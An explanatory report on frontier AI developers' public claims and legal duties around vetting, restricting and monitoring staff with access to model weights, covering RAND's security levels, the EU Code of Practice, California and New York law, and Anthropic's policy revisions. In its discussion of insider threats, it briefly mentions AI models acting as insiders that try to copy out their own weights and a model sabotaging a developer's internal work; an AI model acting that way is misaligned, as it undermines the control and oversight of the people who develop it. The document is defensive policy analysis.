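# What frontier AI developers publicly claim about vetting and controlling staff with access to model weights

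## What counts as a personnel security claim?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train an AI model by using software to adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs its tasks well. The weights hold most of what the developer paid for. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4. The thief needs only hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The stolen copy runs without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor it or switch it off.

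Weight access is the ability to read, copy or change the weights, or to control the systems that hold them. Some employees have this access as part of their job, while an outsider has to get it by exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password or getting into a data centre. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that one compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

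Some outsiders will try to steal weights through an employee. RAND sorted 38 methods of stealing weights into nine groups, one of which consists entirely of methods that target people: bribing an employee, threatening one, or training a candidate who then applies for a job. Recruiters can also lie about who they are, so an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help a supposed ally slow it down without ever learning that the ally was a foreign intelligence service. An insider does not have to mean harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US definition that covers people who do damage "wittingly or unwittingly". It also argues that AI models with access to an organisation's systems are insiders, although the term ordinarily refers to a person with authorised access.

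Most of what developers tell the public about staff with access to model weights appears in or around their safety frameworks, the published documents that set out how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, stronger protections apply. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frameworks in late 2023. METR, a research organisation, helped devise the idea of safety frameworks. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that have one, and eleven of those developers include measures to secure model weights.

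A personnel security claim is a public statement, in a framework or elsewhere, about how a developer screens, trains, restricts or monitors the people who work for it. Training mostly protects against employees being careless or deceived, but a developer has four kinds of control against an employee who intends to steal.

### Four things a developer can claim

Take an engineer who adapts models for new uses and can therefore read the weights.

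Before an employee starts work, the developer screens her by confirming her identity, looking for a criminal record and calling her previous employers. According to Gekker and colleagues, ordinary commercial checks typically stop at criminal records and employment history. They will not reveal debts that someone could exploit or a troubling contact in a foreign intelligence service. A US government clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, and drug use, among other things. A developer that says "We conduct background checks" could mean either kind of screening.

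Repeated checks take place during a person's employment. Someone who passes a check at hiring may owe a great deal of money three years later, and the original check, though still accurate, is then no longer useful. Under the US government's definition of personnel vetting, which RAND quotes in a guide for job applicants, agencies examine people "both when they're hired and throughout their federal service". Gekker and colleagues want AI developers to repeat checks periodically and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly.

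Limits on access apply however trustworthy an engineer is. The developer might let her run experiments on a server that holds the weights but limit how much data she can take out. RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month as an example, at which rate a one-terabyte model would take her about a thousand months to remove. RAND also advises assuming that a useful copy could be a tenth the size of the full file, which would still take about eight years. Colleagues who pooled their quotas would be much faster, so RAND would also cap the number of accounts. Another limit is multi-party authorisation, which prevents the engineer from copying the full weights until other people approve.

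Monitoring records what employees do with their access. The company can see from a log that an employee opened the weights at two in the morning, and an automated alarm goes off if she moves far more data than usual. People also do some of the monitoring. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out, which found that in almost 40 percent of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

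The four controls serve different purposes. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, sort the evidence about insiders by means, motive and opportunity. Vetting addresses motive, while access limits and monitoring address opportunity. They add that even excellent vetting will miss some people, especially foreign agents, so a developer that screens well still needs the other controls.

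A claim about one control is not evidence of another. The voluntary commitments that leading developers made to the White House in 2023 included "a robust insider threat detection program" and limiting weight access "to those whose job function requires it". The first phrase covers detection and the second covers access, but neither mentions background checks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is similarly strict about the access commitment. It gives a developer no credit for restricting access to its code and data unless the developer restricts access to the weights specifically.

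### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe their security using RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attacker a system could probably withstand and includes the measures of the levels below it. The table lists the attacker and the main measures that concern staff at each level. RAND classifies some of these measures under access control or physical security instead of personnel.

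| Level | Attacker | Measures concerning staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Regular compulsory training; drills such as fake phishing emails; monitoring software on devices before they join the internal network |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to weights or sensitive systems; caps on weight access; two-person approval for changes to sensitive code |
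| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | A reliability programme for people with direct weight access, including some monitoring of employees; occasional integrity tests; no weight access for third parties |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No one works with the system alone; physical protection and counterintelligence support for executives and people who handle sensitive material |

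RAND's recommendations on staff tighten most between SL2 and SL3. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer could adopt every SL2 measure without running a background check. At SL3, RAND adds numerical limits on access: at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through an output-limited interface, at most 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies.

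SL4's model for people with direct weight access is the US Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. They estimate that SL5 would take at least five years and would be possible only with help from national security agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since begun to turn SL5 into a standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026).

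RAND's lists are informed judgements about what a careful developer would do, and a developer could have decent reasons to depart from them. RAND built them from published security guidance and interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more at higher levels. They particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, and others thought a cut of that size unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concedes that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict misconduct, though some forms do deter it. It gives no data to support screening people every six months instead of every twelve.

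A developer can adopt the goal of SL3 and reject the six-monthly screening without misusing RAND's scale, because RAND defines each level by a goal, which is to withstand a certain class of attacker. The list of measures for each level, which RAND calls a benchmark, is its estimate of the minimum needed to reach that goal. RAND writes that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google DeepMind, for example, used levels that "indicate goals/principles in line with the RAND framework" in the 2025 version that METR quotes.

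A developer that says "We aim for SL3" has not promised to run background checks, even though they are on the SL3 list. Its claim is also much harder to test than a promise about checks would be. If there is no known theft of the developer's weights, its defences may be excellent, nobody capable may have tried, or someone may have stolen the weights without being noticed.

### How firmly a developer speaks

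Two developers can name the same control but commit to it to very different degrees. The frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey, some of which the developers have since replaced, contain examples of four levels of commitment.

A binding commitment is a public statement of what the developer will do, which the public can hold it to. OpenAI wrote "We will require the following practices for High capability models" and included access management among them. "Binding" refers here to the wording, not to whether a court or regulator could enforce it, though California's SB 53 now obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with" a framework.

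A description of present practice is a claim about what the developer already does. For example, xAI wrote that it "has implemented appropriate information security standards". Such a statement has some value because it can be false when published, but xAI could later drop the practice without breaking a commitment.

A plan describes measures that the developer has yet to adopt. Magic, a company that builds coding models, listed strong internal access controls that it would introduce "if and when" its models proved proficient in certain dangerous areas. A plan can be hard to distinguish from a commitment, since OpenAI's requirement also applies only once a model counts as High. The distinction depends on whether the condition has been met. The developer can't breach the statement before then, but afterwards the same words can become an obligation.

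A developer's recommendation to the industry does not commit anyone, including the developer, to follow it. Google DeepMind recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research and added that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". Google DeepMind could stay at a lower level indefinitely without contradicting that statement.

### A yardstick for the claims

Firmness is only part of what makes a claim informative. Six questions measure how specific it is:

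1. Who is covered: all employees, people with weight access, contractors?
2. What does the developer check: identity and criminal record only, or also finances and foreign ties?
3. How often does it check: once at hiring, at fixed intervals, or after a change of role?
4. Which access depends on the result?
5. Who is excluded, whether a group of workers or a kind of insider that the developer does not claim to stop?
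6. How strong is the verb, on the scale from commitment to recommendation?

RAND's SL3 measure is a fair test because it is more detailed than most statements on the subject. It calls for background checks on all employees and "extensive screening" for those with access to weights or sensitive systems, with an interval of six months. This ties the extra screening to a defined kind of access, but the measure does not specify what the screening examines, how contractors are treated, or that someone who fails loses access. RAND is also only recommending the measure, so it commits no one despite its detail. Conversely, a developer can firmly commit to something vague.

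A claim is checkable if some record could show it to be false. If a developer claimed to follow RAND's six-month rule, a personnel file showing that an engineer with weight access was last screened a year ago would disprove the claim. It is hard to think of a record that would disprove a claim to have a "robust" insider programme, because the developer decides what counts as robust.

Delaney and colleagues list the kinds of record that could settle more precise claims, including the vetting process for high-risk roles, violations of security rules, the approximate number of people at each level of access, and whether the developer logs all use of its internal models. They would also ask about multi-party authorisation for sensitive operations, and about security tests in which the attacker has an insider's help. They want most of this to go to regulators in confidence, because a detailed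 public account of the defences could help an insider get around them.

Developers have good reason to keep some security details confidential, but the reason is stronger for some details than for others. A dishonest engineer would learn a lot from knowing how much data sets off the alarm, but much less from reading that her employer repeats background checks every six months, which she would presumably notice anyway. Confidentiality also means that a regulator can sometimes check a claim that no one else can, so it matters who holds the record as well as whether one exists.

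## What must developers publish about insiders by law?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all address insiders who might steal or alter model weights, but none requires developers to tell the public how they screen staff. An EU code of practice lists background checks among the measures that developers agree to adopt, and they send the details to a regulator. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and penalises false statements about it, but lets them decide whether to screen staff. New York will apply nearly the same rules as California from 1 January 2027.

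### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection. The Code of Practice sets out one way to do that. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, although the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means.

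Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, including the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the insider measures. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories, and the Commission now lists 22. The chapter is relevant to only a few of them. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters write that they had about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

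The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable, the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026 by demanding information, gaining access to models or ordering recalls. For models already on the market, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

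### What the Code lists against insiders

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should stop, and the goal must include insider threats. The Code defines these broadly to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, AI models that try to copy out their own weights, and accidental leaks.

Appendix 4.4 of the chapter lists four measures against insiders. One is "background checks on employees and contractors" who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access to unreleased model parameters", the Code's term for weights, or who could reach the systems that manage such access. Another is training on how to recognise and report insider threats. The other two deal at least partly with models as insiders. Developers are to run models in sandboxes, isolated environments that make it harder for a model to send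 its weights elsewhere, and to check training data for signs of tampering by a person or a model.

Other parts of Appendix 4 also restrict or test staff. The table lists the main measures that apply to people and what Samwald and colleagues left for each developer to decide.

| Control | What the Code lists | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Background checks on employees and contractors with actual or likely weight access | What the check examines, whether anyone repeats it, what happens after a bad result |
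| Training | Lessons on recognising and reporting insider threats | Who attends and how often |
| Permission to use weights | Explicit authorisation of each person, reviewed at least every six months | Who grants it, and whether a second person must agree |
| Size of the group | A limit on how many people can reach weights through an interface without extra protections | The number |
| Monitoring | Alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; intrusion detection on all networks and devices | What counts as suspicious |
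| Testing | "Periodic personnel integrity testing" | The form of the test and the interval |

The six-month interval resembles the one in RAND's SL3 list, but RAND's applies to screening. Under the Code, the developer reviews only whether a person should still have access, which it could do without learning anything new about them. RAND also suggested numerical caps on access, while a limit of any size satisfies the Code. The Code is stricter than RAND on integrity tests, which RAND does not recommend until SL4. Appendix 4 does not include multi-party authorisation.

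The background-check measure answers the question about coverage better than it answers the other five questions used to judge how specific a claim is. It includes contractors, whom RAND's SL3 measure does not mention. It also covers people who "might reasonably obtain" access, such as a network administrator who cannot open the weights today but could give himself permission. Outside evaluators may be covered too. The Code tells developers to give evaluators adequate access to models, but says this does not override the background-check measure.

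The Code doesn't specify what a background check must include or how often it must be repeated. Its glossary defines about 36 terms but not "background check", so an ordinary commercial check and a clearance-style investigation could both qualify. The stated aim is to protect weights from insiders "attempting to gain work-related access", which suggests a check at hiring. Developers would then have to rely on monitoring or integrity tests to catch problems that develop later.

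Even the duty to run checks is not absolute. A signatory may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer might argue that it divides access so finely that no new recruit could get at the weights. A signatory may also phase measures in as its models become more capable. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, so a developer's older closed models lose the Code's protection as open models improve.

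### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Signatories send two documents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The first is their safety framework, which they send unredacted within five business days of approving it. The framework needs only a high-level description of their measures, so most of the detail belongs in the second document, the Model Report. That report is due by the time a model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim version.

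The Model Report must describe every security measure the company has implemented and explain how far those measures match outside guidance. Samwald and colleagues give RAND's report as an example of such guidance. A company that has replaced background checks with something else must justify the substitute. Companies must also pass on any available reports by independent security reviewers. The company may redact the Model Report only where national security law requires it. The AI Office can ask for more, because signatories agree to keep track of their processes and key decisions so that they can prove they followed the Code.

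The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the two documents, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report has to include "high-level descriptions" of security measures, and one sentence saying that the company has protections against insider threats would arguably be enough. A company does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model it has shown to be no riskier than one already assessed.

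This arrangement, in which sensitive records go to a regulator in confidence, is close to what Delaney and colleagues recommend. It makes a developer's claims harder to judge from outside, because the public can read the full requirement but not the evidence that a particular company meets it. OpenAI, for example, signed the chapter and so undertook to run background checks or find an equivalent, but a reader cannot tell from the Code which of the two it did.

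### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires some AI companies to publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics. One is the cybersecurity practices they will use to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

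A framework that discusses only outside hackers would be incomplete, because the law also covers "internal" parties. But a company could cover internal parties by describing access limits and logging, without saying anything about who its employees are. The law mentions neither background checks nor insider-threat training. It also doesn't define "unreleased". A developer could argue that the clause stops applying once a model is on sale, although the more natural reading is that weights remain unreleased until the developer publishes them. The Code is clearer, since its protections last until the weights are available for download or securely deleted.

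Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that one version required a protocol written "in specific detail", which legislators replaced with the duty to describe an approach. They also removed a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030, in which an auditor would have assessed whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The auditor could have checked personnel files to see whether the developer had screened staff as promised.

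The enacted law relies on penalties. A frontier developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer must not make one about how it implements or complies with its framework. Neither prohibition applies if the statement was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The company must meet both conditions, so an honest but unreasonable belief does not excuse it.

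Large developers also face a penalty if they fail to comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a framework states that everyone with weight access has passed a background check, but the head of security knows that fifty contractors never had one. The company has probably violated the law twice, by breaking its framework and by misstating its compliance. If instead an outside vetting firm secretly skipped those checks and the company had no reason to suspect it, the good-faith exception would probably cover the statement. It would not cover the failure to comply, because the California Legislature attached the exception only to the rule on statements.

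Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only California's Attorney General can sue to recover it. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may deter more than the fine, unless a court counts many separate violations.

A developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It may drop a screening commitment, but it must publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification. It may also redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The redaction rule doesn't help readers if the framework never mentioned screening, because there is then nothing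 to redact.

Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a published statement is false. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A security engineer who guards the weights would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a recruiter who orders background checks would. California's general whistleblower law still applies to employees who don't qualify.

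### New York's RAISE Act

According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments replaced much of the original text with text from California's SB 53. The clause on model weights in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is identical to SB 53's, and the rule on false statements and its good-faith exception are the same in substance.

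New York's wording may require developers to publish more about insiders than California's does. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A company that satisfied California with a sentence about protecting weights from internal parties might have to explain in New York how it protects them. The phrase "in detail" does not specifically require a description of background checks, and nobody has yet tested it in court.

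New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The original act would have allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including further publication requirements, so it could require developers to publish facts about screening without a new statute. California's law gives no agency an equivalent general power over what frameworks contain.

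### If an insider does steal the weights

The three regimes also differ on what a company must report after a theft. The Code's signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code's examples include an unauthorised actor moving weights out of secure storage, which seems to cover an engineer who copies weights to sell them.

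In California and New York, theft of model weights, or unauthorised access to them, is a "critical safety incident" in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold a complete copy to a foreign company, her employer would not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records laws, but California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information every year from 2027, and New York's new office will do so from 2028.

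An absence of reported thefts at a developer is therefore weak evidence that its insider controls work.

### Checks without publication, publication without checks

A developer that has signed the Code but has never screened the engineers who can read its weights is breaking its undertaking in the EU, unless it has an adequate alternative. The AI Office could discover this from the Model Report or by asking, but the public could not, because the summary need not mention screening. In California, the same developer may be breaking no rule, even if it is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its framework must address internal parties, but it can do so truthfully by describing access controls. It becomes liable over screening only if it claims to screen.

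California's approach therefore makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because the Attorney General can disprove a statement that is specific enough to check. The law doesn't encourage precision, but developers may still choose it to reassure customers and governments, or because they do run the checks and see no harm in disclosing them.

A developer can close much of the gap itself by using one document for both regimes, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework. If it copies the Code's background-check measure into the framework it publishes under SB 53, a commitment that only the AI Office could examine becomes a public statement that California can penalise if it is false. But the Code does not say what a check examines or how often it takes place, so a developer that repeated its wording exactly could comply with both regimes by running one criminal-record search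 per person, at hiring.

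## What did Anthropic promise about insiders from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before the EU or California had passed its AI law, and revised it three times by May 2025. Throughout that period it promised to restrict and monitor access to model weights, but never to check the backgrounds of the people who had that access. The last revision also narrowed the promise by no longer requiring Anthropic's main security standard to stop employees who already had access to the weights.

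### Version 1.0 listed measures

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. In 2023 Anthropic's best model was at ASL-2. Anthropic reserved ASL-3 for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could carry out some dangerous tasks on their own.

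For ASL-2, Anthropic (2023) repeated almost word for word its White House commitments to limit access to model weights by job function and to establish an insider threat detection programme. An appendix added compulsory security training for all employees and the sentence "An insider risk program should tie access to job roles".

The ASL-3 measures were stricter. Staff would access the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, and would know the company monitored their activity. Insider threat programmes would "require multi-party controls and incentivize reporting risks". A dedicated red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, would test for insider threats.

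Some of these measures are specific enough to check. For example, a record of an engineer downloading the weights directly to her laptop would show that Anthropic had not implemented the managed interfaces. But Anthropic worded the commitment more loosely, writing "We commit to the following security themes" and then mostly describing what "should" happen.

Version 1.0 did not exclude any kind of insider. Its goal for ASL-3 was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. It excluded only about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. In a rough sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic suggested that theft should be prohibitively costly for states "even with the help of a significant number of employees".

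### Version 2.0 listed attackers

In version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic replaced the list of ASL-3 measures with a requirement to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company wanted to be able to adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved.

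The new text contained less about staff. It omitted multi-party controls and the promise to tell employees about monitoring. At ASL-3, Anthropic now expected its access controls to include "weight access minimization and monitoring". The ASL-2 appendix still linked access to job roles, but the policy no longer included the commitment to establish an insider threat detection programme. However, Anthropic wrote that the policy helped to satisfy its White House commitments.

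Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers it meant to stop, but qualified this in a footnote. The footnote, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) kept from version 2.0, promised controls "to mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic did not define that phrase, but it presumably refers to skilled employees whom a government has recruited, planted or blackmailed.

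The change clarified which insiders Anthropic's measures were supposed to stop, which version 1.0 never specified, but it made the promise harder to check. A company can adopt every measure on a list and still be vulnerable to theft. However, someone could use an access log to show that Anthropic lacked multi-party controls, while "highly protected" is as hard to disprove as "robust".

Anthropic planned audits of whether its controls worked, including independent tests by expert attackers. It promised to share the findings with management, not with the public. It also promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written the required report on its safeguards without judging whether they would stop an engineer from stealing the weights.

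### The plans of October 2024

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a description of the safeguards it planned for ASL-3. Four of the plans directly concerned staff:

- Anthropic would use "multiple clearance levels" and permissions for each role to decide which employees could see sensitive material, including its training techniques.
- It would teach employees about insider risk and set up a "structured insider threat program" that encouraged them to report concerns.
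- It would end standing high-privilege access to the weights. An employee who needed them would confirm the request on a hardware device, give a reason and obtain employee approval. The access would be temporary and as narrow as possible.
- Security staff would monitor access to the weights by hand as well as with automated alerts, and would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

The list doesn't mention background checks. Anthropic described what its "clearance levels" would control but not what an employee had to do to reach one, so the term doesn't necessarily imply the kind of investigation a government clearance involves. Anthropic uses the term similarly in the policy itself, where it promises to share summaries of safety reports with "regular-clearance staff".

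Anthropic called these descriptions "non-binding", so it could activate ASL-3 without adopting any particular item. It said many of the security measures were already in place but did not say which. In 2023 it had promised to publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented once RAND's report on securing weights came out. RAND published the report in May 2024, and five months later Anthropic published a list that mixed existing measures with future ones.

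### The exclusion of May 2025

Version 2.2, which changed one footnote, took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4, so it never applied the ASL-3 Security Standard to a released model under the older, broader wording.

The new footnote divides insiders by their access. Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk", meaning risk from someone who has neither lasting nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights". It defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to those systems or "can request time-limited access". The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition is based on access, not skill. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from ASL-3.

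The engineer who adapts models for new uses and can read the weights might decide to sell a copy to a rival company. Under version 2.1, she was within the scope of ASL-3 because she had no connection to a government. Under version 2.2, she is outside it regardless of her motive, even if her plan is clumsy. Version 2.2 also excludes a colleague who has no access now but may request it for two hours.

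A recruiter in the same office who cannot request access to the weights is a basic insider, so Anthropic still promised to guard against her. But she can steal the weights only by first gaining access the company never gave her, perhaps by stealing an engineer's laptop and password, so she is in much the same position as an outside hacker with a staff badge. If she were working for a foreign government, the standard would not cover her either.

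| Insider | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer with weight access who wants money | Covered | Excluded |
| Engineer who can request temporary access and wants money | Covered | Excluded |
| Recruiter without access, acting alone | Covered | Covered |
| Recruiter without access, working for a foreign state | Unclear | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated engineer working for a foreign state | Excluded | Excluded |

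The older versions are unclear about a recruiter who works for a foreign state because two passages conflict. The footnote excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders, but the main text excluded any state programme that specifically targeted Anthropic, including through "insider compromise". The May 2025 change therefore most clearly affected employees acting for themselves, for another company or for criminals.

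The standard still covered criminal hackers, so Anthropic had to defend against a gang that took over the engineer's account without her knowledge. Anthropic's promise is less clear if the gang bribed her, because the standard covered the gang but not her.

Anthropic did not publish how many employees could request access. The exclusion was fairly narrow if it covered a few dozen people, but if it covered most of the technical staff, the standard left out most of the people best placed to steal the weights.

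### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic argued that insider theft adds little to the two dangers that trigger ASL-3 security. One is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's scenarios for this danger involve large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to lead to such widespread use. It also argued that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" would not change the risk much.

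The other danger is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic was mainly worried that such a model would sabotage work inside the company, which could happen even if no one stole the model.

The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable, because someone with little technical training is more likely to find a jailbreak online than a corrupt engineer and the hardware to run a stolen model. The point about small numbers is weaker, because a single thief could publish the weights or sell them to someone who would. Anthropic's own report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), explained that stolen weights could give malicious actors the "persistent and unfettered access" that its weapons scenarios involve. A model that can do a researcher's job would also be worth stealing for a less cautious competitor that wanted to speed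 up its own research.

The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard because it could not meet the original version, but no public evidence confirms or rules this out. Anthropic recorded the change before activating the standard, as its policy required, and called it "a minor revision" on its updates page. The edit was short, but it removed every employee with access to the systems that process the weights from the list of people the standard had to stop.

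### What Anthropic reported putting in place

Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not determined that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. It reported more than 100 new security controls and described some of them.

The control that most directly affects staff is two-party control, Anthropic's name for a form of multi-party authorisation. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second party to authorise the request at the time. The permission expires automatically. This closely matches the October 2024 plan.

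Two-party control restricts the engineer whom the footnote excludes, but Anthropic did not promise that its safeguards would be enough to stop her. The control may explain why the footnote mentions people who "can request" access. Once nobody has standing access, the people best placed to steal the weights are those whose requests a colleague would normally approve.

Anthropic also began to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, similar to the monthly quota RAND suggested. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to eventually become low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed.

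Other measures affected staff less directly. Company devices would run only approved software, some code changes needed extra reviews, and automated alerts flagged suspicious activity. Partners that host Anthropic's models had to have equivalent controls, including "insider threat protections". Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security and related roles, compared with the around 8 percent it had reported a year earlier. The standard anticipated 5 to 10 percent.

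Most of these statements describe present practice, and some can be checked. For example, a log showing that someone opened the weights without a second person's approval would be evidence against Anthropic's description of two-party control. It might not be conclusive, because Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

The report also shows that excluding sophisticated insiders is awkward in practice. Anthropic considered "coercing employees to assist in attacks" as one method of attack. Criminals using this method would choose an engineer with access to the weights, but that engineer counts as a sophisticated insider and is out of scope.

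By May 2025, Anthropic had publicly described in some detail how an engineer obtained access to the weights, but the measures it described did not include background checks. It described only a selection of its controls, so this isn't evidence that it ran no checks.

### Do cloud providers' employees count as insiders?

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka argued that this put the company in breach of version 2.2. The argument has five premises:

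1. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against "corporate espionage teams", and that includes any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. None of the exclusions applies to them. Their employees are not Anthropic's insiders. They also don't belong with the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources, because the theft would not require a novel attack and because too many other companies have similar abilities.
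3. The weights are in many ordinary data centres that these companies run. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions in which their customers can use Claude.
4. A senior executive at one of the companies could give a team almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by getting someone to alter the access logs.
5. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what would make this harder, and wrote that most of it was not yet standard practice in data centres.

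Habryka objected mainly to the mismatch between Anthropic's policy and its conduct, and did not consider its choice especially reckless. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss specific partnerships. If he was right, premise 4 or premise 5 is false, but he gave no detail that a reader could check. According to Habryka, Clinton later wrote privately that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025 dealt with the concern. That is an objection to premise 2.

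Holden Karnofsky made the same objection in public. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Karnofsky took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, regardless of employer, and thought that a US government definition supported this. He argued that it makes sense to group these people together because anyone with authorised access is hard to defend against. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners or that their executives would approve such theft.

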